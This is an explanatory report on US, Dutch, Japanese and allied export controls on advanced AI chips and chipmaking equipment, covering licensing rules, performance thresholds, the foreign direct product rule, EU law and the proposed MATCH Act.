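# Plurilateral Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips: Effectiveness and Accountability

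## What are plurilateral export controls, and why are they used for AI chips?

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending goods, software or technical know-how abroad without government permission. A plurilateral export control is coordinated by a small group of governments outside any body open to all states. Each government belongs to the group because its companies supply the controlled item. AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, are a leading current example. The United States restricts sales of these chips to China, and together with the Netherlands and Japan it restricts sales of the machines that make them. Taiwan and South Korea also matter to the outcome because the main makers of the processors and their memory are based there.

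### How an export control works

In the United States, a company that wants to export a product first checks the Commerce Control List, which is kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department. The list gives each controlled item a code and shows which destinations require a licence. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers containing them 4A090. If the product needs a licence for its destination, the company applies, and officials review the application under a policy that BIS has already announced. That policy may be a presumption of approval, case-by-case review or a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. A change to the review policy can matter as much as a change to the list. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), Nvidia's H200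 chip stayed on the list, but applications to export it to China moved from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

Lists of items are only part of the system. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, distinguishes four types of US control:

- A list-based control attaches to the item.
- An end-user control attaches to the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that suppliers need a licence to serve, among them the Chinese technology company Huawei and the equipment maker Naura.
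- An end-use control attaches to the purpose. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence for otherwise uncontrolled items that will go into making advanced chips in China. For processors, BIS at first drew the line at the "16-nanometre" generation of manufacturing and anything newer.
- A services control attaches to people. An American engineer needs a licence to support advanced chip production in China even if all the equipment is foreign.

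The overlap between item lists and user lists makes evasion harder, because a chip on the item list is still controlled when the buyer is a new front company that isn't on any user list.

Controls also differ in how many governments impose them. The US rules of October 2022 were unilateral because the United States acted alone. The arrangement became plurilateral in 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan introduced equipment controls after a reported deal with the United States. A multilateral regime is a standing group of governments with common control lists. One example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) and can add an item to its lists only if every member, including Russia, agrees.

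### Who makes an AI chip

Countries have a case for acting as a group because the chip industry is spread across borders. Nvidia designs the H200 in California, and its American rival AMD designs the comparable MI325X, but neither company owns a factory that could make such a chip. TSMC makes both chips in Taiwan.

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. South Korea dominates this market. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts second-quarter revenue shares at 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American company Micron (the figures are rounded estimates and add up to 101%). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM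 in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion, though Bernstein inferred both numbers from regional export statistics. Which company leads makes little difference to export controls, because both are under the South Korean government's jurisdiction.

The Chinese producer CXMT has almost no share of the market in the HBM estimates, but it has a larger share of the market for DRAM, the type of memory from which HBM is built. It had 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 10% in the second, according to figures from the research company Counterpoint in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

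The factories depend in turn on lithography machines, which print circuits with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the newest kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. It competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan in older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can also print advanced chips. The factories also need machines that deposit thin films of material, etch them away and inspect the result. The big suppliers of these are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA) and Japanese (Tokyo Electron).

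The United States is strong in chip design and some chipmaking equipment, but it does not control every chokepoint in the supply chain. If it alone bans a sale, a foreign supplier may make the sale instead, a problem known as backfilling. American officials recognized this from the start. After the October 2022 rules, one told Reuters, in a remark quoted by CSIS, that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

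### American law in foreign factories

The partners do not all control the same things. A Dutch regulation of June 2023 requires a licence to export certain advanced chipmaking equipment, and Japan's measures of the same year cover 23 types of equipment, but neither controls AI chips. CSIS found no ally with a China-wide control on advanced chips, apart from a partial exception in Taiwan. US law is therefore the main legal barrier to shipping a processor from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese buyer, even if the processor never enters the United States.

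US law has that reach mainly because of the foreign direct product rule, under which the US claims authority over goods made abroad with US technology. The version for AI chips is paragraph (h) of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. For the rule to apply, the item must be a listed AI chip, a computer containing one, or related technology. It must also be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant where at least one essential piece of equipment is such a product. If the destination is also within scope, the item is subject to US law, and the exporter then checks whether the sale needs a licence. Since advanced factories everywhere use some American tools or software, the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip. It now applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's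 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS went further for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, when it extended US controls to foreign-made machines that contain any US-origin chip. Chips made with American machines count as US-origin for this purpose, and CSIS notes that effectively all chips therefore qualify.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is subject to US law if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, generally 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few such as Iran and North Korea. For example, a $100,000 instrument that a German company builds for a Chinese customer is subject to US law if it contains $30,000 of controlled American parts, but not if it contains $20,000, unless another rule applies. A processor made in Taiwan may contain hardly any American parts, so controls on chips rely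 mainly on the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how a product was made. BIS can also remove the de minimis allowance. It did so in November 2026 for AI chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster describe the effect as "see-through", meaning that an American chip stays under control even after a foreign manufacturer has built it into a server.

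### Which chips count

The US list defines an AI chip mainly by its arithmetic speed. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the formula for the measure, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. These steps make up most of a neural network's computation. The factor of 2 reflects the industry's practice of counting each step as two operations. Anyone with a data sheet can therefore calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the inputs. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 1,000 × 8 = 8,000.

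The main threshold is 4,800, so that chip is well over it. BIS gives two examples that score exactly 4,800, which are 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying by bit length makes the two comparable, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest score counts. Makers often advertise a faster speed for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but the rule uses the speed without that shortcut. The threshold appears to be unchanged, since none of the November 2026 amendments listed by Morrison Foerster alters it.

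A limit on TPP alone would encourage buyers to order many smaller chips just below it. The list therefore also has a test based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (counting only areas made with modern transistor designs). A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more falls into the strictest category if its density is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 6, so it falls into that category. If its area were 1,500 square millimetres, its density would be 2 and it would fall into a middle category, for which exports to fewer destinations needed a licence under the 2025 text. Both categories exempt chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, which includes many gaming processors. A separate limit covers HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes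 per second per square millimetre.

Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are both far above the main threshold. Nvidia's specifications give the H200 about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion, for a TPP of roughly 20,900. Both chips need a licence for export to China, but they fall under the TPP ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review, the MI325X by only about 100.

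### The US rules in outline

On 7 October 2022 BIS added list entries for AI chips, computers containing them, and certain chipmaking equipment, and put end-use controls on supercomputers and advanced chip production in China. It adopted a presumption of denial for the end-use controls. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a law firm's summary, notes that end users in China with headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries got case-by-case review instead. BIS invited public comment only after issuing the rule. In the revised version a year later, BIS (2023) defended not seeking comment first, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

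The first chip entry covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by lowering the second. BIS judged that the resulting products offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one of them, the H800.

The October 2023 rules closed that loophole by replacing the old criteria with simpler tests of performance and density. They also extended the chip controls from China and Macau to a wider group of countries, with a presumption of approval for most buyers there and a presumption of denial for China. The licence requirement now also depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country needs a licence just as its parent does. Later changes raised some doubt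 about whether this headquarters provision still applied, but BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A companion rule, also issued in October 2023, covered equipment.

The two most recent changes move the controls in different directions. The January 2026 rule opened a route to China for chips under the 21,000 ceiling whose memory bandwidth is also below a set limit. Among many other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch. The route is open only for exports from the United States, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries.

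In November 2026 BIS tightened its controls again. It restored licence requirements for the wider group of countries from 2023 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, in which chips pass through a third country to a forbidden user. The same rule covers remote access, the use of chips in a foreign data centre over a network. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule keeps much of that position and regulates the hardware. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H200s.

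### What the controls are for

Officials have given several reasons for these rules, and not all of them call for the same policy. The original reason was military: BIS said in 2023 that it aimed to limit China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its armed forces, and named weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance as the uses it feared. AI was part of this argument because models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of such weapons. BIS also said it wanted to avoid undercutting American technological leadership or interfering unduly with ordinary trade.

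Later statements are broader. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, said in December 2023 that America was a couple of years ahead of China in chips and AI: "No way are we going to let them catch up." The stated purpose of BIS's December 2024 rule was to impair the ability to produce advanced chips, which makes China's chip industry itself the target. The January 2026 rule refers to maintaining American technological superiority, and in a November 2026 press release BIS (2026) included among its goals both stopping circumvention and promoting American technology around the world. The Dutch government relied on a provision of EU law that allows national controls for public security, a narrower ground than keeping a commercial lead.

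Effectiveness here means how much a control delays or weakens the target's capability compared with what would have happened without it. Which capability to measure depends on the aim. A strong Chinese language model is evidence about the lead in AI, but little evidence about missiles or surveillance. The number of advanced chips that Chinese factories make is directly relevant to the December 2024 aim, but if the Chinese army needs only a few thousand processors, it might get them anyway. The aims can also conflict. A licensed sale of H200s to a company in Shanghai adds to the computing power that the 2022 rules were meant to deny, but it also helps keep Chinese customers on American hardware.

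## How do a few governments agree on chip controls and put them into force?

No government has published a text of the 2023 arrangement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The public record consists of the rules each country issued under its own law, along with letters, press conferences and remarks by unnamed officials.

### The deal of January 2023

The United States and the Netherlands had already dealt with each other on this subject. According to CSIS, the first Trump administration reportedly persuaded the Netherlands in 2019 to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China by showing Dutch leaders classified intelligence. A Dutch defence ministry memo of October 2020 documents the request, mentioning an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, but the intelligence briefing is only reported.

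In October 2022 the United States consulted its partners, then acted before any had agreed to follow. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, written a few weeks after the talks ended, gives two reasons for acting first. Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, so a delay would have let them buy more, and American officials wanted to show that they would not ask allies to bear costs that the United States refused to bear itself. American companies had no foreign rival for the 11 types of machine listed in the new rule, but acting first risked making it worthwhile for a Dutch or Japanese competitor to develop substitutes once those companies were shut out of China. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace the American machines on its own, and as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

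The talks ended in late January 2023. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", since they still had details to work out. Sources with knowledge of the talks confirmed that the Dutch and Japanese governments would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China and stop their companies from taking over the sales American companies lost.

CSIS had to infer where the line for lithography lay. It started from the Wassenaar list, which at the time covered a lithography machine if its light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if it could print features of 45 nanometres or less. The best DUV machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the silicon wafer, a method called immersion. They also escaped the second test, because the list prescribes a formula for feature size:

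smallest feature = wavelength × 0.35 ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. In the best immersion machines it is 1.35, so the formula gives 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres. Chipmakers get well below that by exposing the same layer several times, but the formula doesn't account for this. The list therefore covered only EUV machines, which the Dutch were already withholding, and any new Dutch promise had to go beyond it. CSIS concluded that the new limit was most likely set at immersion DUV. It thought the understanding probably also covered machine components, but called the inclusion of consulting services more speculative.

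All three governments kept quiet about the agreement, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. Some of its terms may never become public, since the Dutch government can switch from reviewing export license applications case by case to a presumption of denial without announcing it.

### From the letter to the rules

The Dutch government made its first official statement on 8 March 2023, when the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, wrote to parliament that it would control exports of additional DUV machines. As CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* points out, the letter did not mention the United States, Japan or China. Its three stated aims were to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons of mass destruction, prevent unwanted long-term dependencies, and maintain Dutch technological leadership.

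Japan announced its controls on 23 types of equipment later the same month, including lithography machines at the level of 193-nanometre DUV or better and machines for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said, "We do not have one particular country in mind with these measures." The Japanese licence requirement applies to all destinations, so it formally covers more countries than the American one.

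Japan's rules took effect in July 2023. The Dutch government issued its regulation in June, and it took effect in September. Chinese buyers bought more equipment before the rules took effect. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, with most of the machines coming from the Netherlands and Japan.

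The published Dutch and Japanese rules were narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export administration, had told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would include no controls on Dutch or Japanese citizens who supported advanced chip production in China or on named Chinese companies, and none aimed specifically at China's own production of chipmaking equipment. Licensing policies could also differ. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial, so a Japanese company might get a licence for a sale that BIS would refuse to an American competitor.

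China treated the three countries' rules as a single arrangement, although the three governments did not. At a World Trade Organization meeting in April 2023, Chinese officials encouraged those governments to formally notify the organization of their plans.

### Changes since 2023

The first Dutch regulation did not cover two older ASML immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and the NXT:1980i. The United States wanted them controlled too, and from late 2023 ASML needed an American licence to ship them to some Chinese factories. On 7 September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own licence for both models, according to Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). Schreinemacher's successor, Reinette Klever, said she had made the decision "for reasons of security". The change widened the Dutch controls, but it also moved the decision on each sale from Washington to The Hague, where officials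 can still grant a licence.

The Netherlands and Japan both kept adding items to their controls. The Netherlands announced controls on quantum, semiconductor and additive manufacturing items in October 2024, and on measuring and testing equipment in January 2025. Japan added scanning electron microscopes and technology for the newest transistor designs in September 2024, and proposed adding 21 more items in January 2025. The January 2025 Dutch announcement, like those before it, did not mention China. Coordination became more public in February 2025, when President Trump and Prime Minister Ishiba said after meeting that their governments would continue to discuss aligning their technology policies, "including through export controls".

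### What each government has the power to control

The arrangement depends on what each partner's law allows. CSIS compared these legal powers in March 2025. In the last two columns of the table, "weapons" mainly means weapons of mass destruction.

| | Items outside the multilateral lists | Named users | End uses | Servicing and other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, for a single country if it chooses, and for many goods made abroad | Yes, through the Entity List | Weapons; advanced chip production in China | Americans need a licence to support advanced chip production in China |
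| European Union | Common list; since 2025 it has included some such items | No list; sanctions need unanimity | Weapons; military use in embargoed countries; cyber-surveillance | Weapons and certain military uses |
| Netherlands | Yes, by national list | No list | As EU | As EU |
| Japan | Yes | A list limited to weapons programmes and some military uses | Weapons | Weapons |
| South Korea | Since August 2024, if a group of countries agrees on them | A list based on UN sanctions | Weapons | Weapons |
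| Taiwan | Yes, including 12 categories of chipmaking equipment for China | Yes | Weapons | None in export control law |

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act used to let the trade ministry control goods only in accordance with the international regimes. In August 2024 the legislature added "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which seems to cover an informal group such as the one formed in 2023. By March 2025 the government had not used the new power for chips. A separate law requires companies to get approval before exporting any of 76 "national core technologies", and an industry association says the government has often used this law to stop transfers to China.

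Taiwan does not belong to any of the multilateral regimes, but it copies the EU's control list into its own law. It also announced that it would support enforcement of the October 2022 American rule. Because TSMC makes so many AI chips, that support matters more for them than Taiwan's own control list does. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted users.

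None of the partners has a real counterpart to the foreign direct product rule, and a control that applies only within a country's borders is easier to get around. CSIS gives the example of Japan's 2019 restrictions on chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Japanese companies legally moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which largely defeated the purpose of the restrictions.

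Servicing is the other large gap, because a lithography machine needs repair, calibration and software updates for as long as it runs. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821, the main EU law on dual-use exports, defines "technical assistance" broadly enough to include repair and maintenance. However, Article 8 requires a licence only when the assistance relates to items that may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A member state can extend this requirement to items that are not on the EU list, but only on the same grounds. The article also exempts the minimum work needed to install, run, maintain or repair an item that left the EU under an export licence. An ASML engineer who repairs a licensed machine in a commercial Chinese factory would therefore not normally need a licence for the work itself.

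The Dutch government has more control over what the engineer brings along, because its national list covers software and technology as well as machines. CSIS mentions an allegation that the government declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines already in China and supply parts for them.

### Can the Netherlands and Japan go beyond the Wassenaar list?

Two publications from the think tank CSIS disagree on whether the two governments can control items outside the multilateral lists. A 2025 comparison found that both could, and had done so. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a spring 2026 commentary by different authors, states that neither can impose unilateral controls on anything the Wassenaar Arrangement does not already cover.

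The Dutch regulation of June 2023 cites Article 9 of EU Regulation 2021/821, which allows a member state to ban the export of a dual-use item that is not on the EU list, or require a licence for it, "for reasons of public security" or for human rights considerations. The member state must notify the European Commission and the other member states without delay and give its precise reasons, but it does not need their consent. A ministerial regulation was enough because the existing Dutch decree on strategic goods already provided for controls under Article 9, although ASML had expected that parliament would have to pass a new law.

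Before the Dutch letter appeared, CSIS had expected the government to rely on Article 4 of the EU regulation instead, because American officials kept stressing the link between chips, supercomputers and nuclear weapons. Article 4 covers unlisted items that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and it normally takes effect when the authorities notify an exporter about the items. It is better suited to stopping a suspicious order than to controlling a whole class of machines, most of which go to commercial factories. A list under Article 9 applies to every order for the listed items, and the authorities don't need proof about the buyer.

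Preventing military use is easier to justify as public security under Article 9 than maintaining technological leadership, the third aim in Schreinemacher's letter. CSIS assumes that the government relied on public security for that aim too. A control that only protected a commercial lead would have a weaker legal basis.

Japan can also impose controls unilaterally under Article 48 of its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act when an export "is deemed to obstruct the maintenance of international peace and security", as CSIS quotes it. The government used that power in 2023 for 23 types of equipment that no multilateral regime controlled. The 2026 commentary is therefore wrong about the law in both countries. Its description of their political preferences is better supported. Both governments would rather act through agreed lists, and both worry about retaliation and the cost to their leading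 companies.

The Dutch rules name no particular country, which also looks more like a choice than a legal necessity. Under Article 3 of the EU regulation, a member state's controls on unlisted items may apply "to all or certain destinations", although German officials told CSIS that they would have to use sanctions to restrict exports to a single country. Dutch officials can still license selectively, since they consider the destination and the end user when they decide on each application.

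### How one country's list spreads through the EU

Article 10 of the EU regulation gives other member states a way to follow a national list. For example, a German company might want to export a machine that is on the Dutch list but not on the EU or German ones. It needs a licence if the Commission has published the Dutch list and the German authorities have told the company that the machine may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. The Dutch control therefore applies to exporters in other member states only when their own governments choose to notify them.

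The Commission's first compilation of national lists, published in October 2023, included the Dutch chipmaking controls (WTTL, *EU compiling national export controls lists*). The July 2026 version contains lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland (Lester 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). The Finnish list covers high-performance processors such as GPUs (the type Nvidia sells for AI) and Google's TPUs. In March 2025, by contrast, CSIS found almost nothing comparable among the allies. Unless an entry states otherwise, these national controls apply to every destination outside the EU.

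The EU can also add items to its common list when Russia blocks agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the European Union's *EU list of dual use items* (2025), the member states informed the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission then amended the list, and Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* notes that the new version includes items that the multilateral regimes have not yet adopted.

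The most recent update to the common list took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) reports that the update added equipment for EUV lithography and for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, and expanded the entry for integrated circuits. Every member state must require a licence for items on the list, but national authorities decide the applications, so two governments can apply the same entry and reach opposite decisions.

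### Exemptions for countries with their own controls

A partner has less reason to write its own rules if its companies will need American permission anyway. The United States has therefore offered relief from some of its controls to countries that adopt similar ones. In 2022, for example, it exempted countries committed to "substantially similar" controls on Russia and Belarus from the licence requirements of its foreign direct product rules for those two destinations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

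BIS built the same idea into the chip controls in September 2024, when it introduced licence requirements for advanced technologies and an exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC). The exception applies item by item. If Japan has an equivalent control on an item and BIS's table lists Japan for that item, an American company can ship it there without applying for a licence. *New BIS License Type C70*, a notice to companies that file export declarations, lists the first eligible countries as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands was not among them. BIS revised the table the following month.

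The equipment rule of December 2024 uses exemptions on a larger scale. It contains two new foreign direct product rules, described in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. One covers certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment bound for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The other covers items bound for companies specially marked on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists 33 countries that are excluded from some of the equipment licence requirements. The list includes the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan.

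A machine made with American technology, and of a type the equipment rule covers, needs an American licence if the seller ships it from South Korea to a factory in China. If the seller ships it from Japan instead, the exemption applies and the Japanese government decides whether to allow the sale, under a policy that may be more lenient than BIS's.

Equivalent controls cannot have been the only test for exempting the 33 countries. The list includes every EU member except Cyprus and Malta, while CSIS names only five that had recently introduced controls beyond the multilateral lists. Countries with no significant equipment makers were probably exempted because they can do little backfilling, so exempting them does little to weaken US controls. South Korea does make such equipment, and BIS decided that it lacked equivalent controls. The December 2024 rules also cover South Korean high-bandwidth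 memory. CSIS expected that South Korea might be exempted if it adopted similar rules.

Both exemptions appear to still be in force. The list of 33 countries was in the American regulations in March 2026 (CustomsMobile, *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*), and the IEC exception was in an August 2026 copy of the rules (Lexaris, *15 CFR Part 740*). Their future is less certain because Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would extend American equipment controls to partners that had not adopted comparable ones within 150 days (Xinhua, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*, 2026).

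## Why do partners join, and what makes them resist?

A government that stops its own company from selling to China gives up profits, jobs and tax revenue at home. If the restriction works, the whole group becomes more secure, including any member that kept selling. So a government may want the machines kept out of China but prefer that another member give up the sales.

### A game between two suppliers

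Suppose two countries, A and B, are the only suppliers of a machine, and each must decide whether to sell it to a rival or restrict it. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first. Each combines a country's profit from sales with the value it puts on keeping the machine from the rival, which A cares about more than B does.

| | B sells | B restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells** | (5, 5) | (8, 0) |
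| **A restricts** | (0, 8) | (14, 4) |

If both sell, they share the market and get 5 each. If only one restricts, the rival still gets the machines. The country that restricted loses its customers and gains no security, while the other takes its sales and gets 8. If both restrict, neither sells anything but the rival goes without them, which is worth 14 to A and only 4 to B.

B does better by selling, whatever A does. If A sells, B gets 5 from selling and 0 from restricting. If A restricts, B gets 8 from selling and 4 from restricting. A would restrict if B did too, since it would then get 14 from restricting and only 8 from selling. But A knows that B will sell, and restricting alone would leave A with 0, so A sells as well. Together they get 10, whereas joint restriction would have given them 18.

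A can get a different result by restricting first and changing what B stands to gain. If A offers B a payment of 4.5 for restricting too, B gets 8.5 from restricting and 8 from selling, so it restricts, and A keeps 9.5. Both are better off than when both were selling. A could instead threaten a penalty of 4.5 on B's sales. Selling would then bring B only 3.5, less than the 4 it gets from restricting, so B would again restrict. But B would end up with 4, down from 5 at the start, and A would get the full 14.

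For A the threat is the better bargain, because it costs nothing if B gives in. B has every reason to prefer the payment.

The order of events also affects how much A must pay B to join. If A and B could sign a binding agreement before either restricted, B would compare the deal with its original 5, and a payment of just over 1 would be enough. Once A has restricted, B compares the deal with the 8 it could earn by backfilling, so A has to offer more than 4. The United States restricted first in October 2022, though it faced less risk than A does in the game because no foreign company could immediately take over those sales.

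### How the MATCH Act would work

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act relies mainly on the penalty. As introduced, the bill gave allies 150 days to adopt controls like the American ones. In April 2026, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, offered a substitute that extended this to 240 days (US House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026).

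It begins with a review. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year for five years, BIS and the State Department would identify "key chokepoint" chipmaking equipment, in coordination with the Energy and Defense Departments. A machine or component is a chokepoint if no "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and possibly others) makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Their list would have to include, among other things, all equipment for which the United States or any supplier ally already requires a licence with a presumption of denial.

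The agencies would also identify key factories, including plants in China that make advanced chips and any facility of a Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment.

Diplomacy would start as soon as the bill became law. American officials would ask each "allied supplier country", meaning any ally that makes chokepoint equipment, for two kinds of control:

- For chokepoint equipment, a licence requirement covering the whole of China, with a presumption of denial, and a licence requirement for servicing. Existing factories in China that belong to foreign companies would be exempt for as long as they stay in foreign hands.
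- For key factories, a presumption of denial for practically anything that American law can reach, and a licence requirement for servicing.

An ally could use other rules if they had "the same practical effect".

| Days after enactment | What the April text requires |
|---|---|
| 90 | Review of chokepoint equipment and key factories |
| 120 | Report to Congress on the talks with allies |
| 240 | Certification that all supplier allies have matched the controls, or a list of those that have not |
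| 300 | Latest possible deadline, if the Commerce Secretary uses the single 60-day waiver |

If the agencies could not certify that every supplier ally had complied, the Commerce Secretary would have to extend American controls to exports from the countries on the list. The methods suggested in the text include withdrawing licence exemptions that allies now enjoy, such as the one for 33 countries in the December 2024 equipment rules, and restricting what foreign manufacturers may do with essential American components. For instance, ASML gets light sources for its DUV machines from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, so BIS could forbid their use in machines bound for China. The controls would also apply to foreign-made products with any controlled American content, whereas the usual threshold for China is 25% of the product's value. BIS would write to the equipment makers' chief executives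 to explain their new obligations and the penalties for breaking them.

If the agencies later found that an ally had put all the required controls in place, they could lift the American controls on its exports after sending Congress the evidence and a monitoring plan. If they then found that the ally had materially weakened its controls, they would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. Weakening could include a change in how the ally decides on licences, so American officials would be judging the decisions of Dutch and Japanese licensing officers until the law expired, which under the April text would be after five years.

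### Payment or penalty?

In the terms of the game, the MATCH Act penalizes B for continuing to sell. Under the release clause, an ally that complies is spared the American controls but receives no payment, so it ends up with 4, as B did under the threat. The only hint of a payment is in the 120-day report, in which officials must assess "any additional incentives needed to encourage adoption", but the bill provides no money for them.

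The strict deadline makes the threat more believable, because allies know that a president can be talked out of a punishment that is optional. Under the April text, the Secretary "shall" act. Even the 60-day delay is hard to get, since the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy would all have to agree, and officials would have to certify that the ally was already taking concrete steps towards adopting the controls. But the agencies keep some discretion, because they decide what counts as a chokepoint and whether an ally's rules have the same practical effect. A US administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Dutch government could apply these tests leniently.

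The text also protects American companies from the outcome in which A restricts alone. It forbids any use of the waiver that would harm American companies' technological leadership relative to companies from allied countries. Under another clause, nothing in the act directs the agencies to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice.

Allies would have trouble meeting the demands even if they wanted to, because their laws give them little power over named users and servicing. The Netherlands might get close by refusing licences for spare parts and software, because engineers can't do much without them. A formal licence requirement for servicing commercial factories would probably take a change in EU law, which is hard to imagine within 240 days.

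Giving allies more time also gives Chinese buyers more time to stockpile, as they did in the summer of 2023 before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. Under the April text, officials who want the 60-day extension must tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

### The version in the defence bill

Supporters of the MATCH Act attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its own version of that bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, so the vote is a poor measure of support for chip controls.

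The negotiated bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes the MATCH Act, new requirements for companies to track their chips, and a measure giving Congress power over advanced chip exports.

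Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that companies can currently sell to China. That matches the basic idea of the April text, but negotiators may have changed or dropped its deadlines and definitions. If the bill kept the 240-day deadline and the president signed it in December, allies would have until August 2027.

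As of 9 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. The House could vote on the defence bill this week, but the Senate would then have to pass the same text and the president would have to sign it. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) describes Congress as on track to pass the measures within days. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had approved them the week before, which allowed them to advance.

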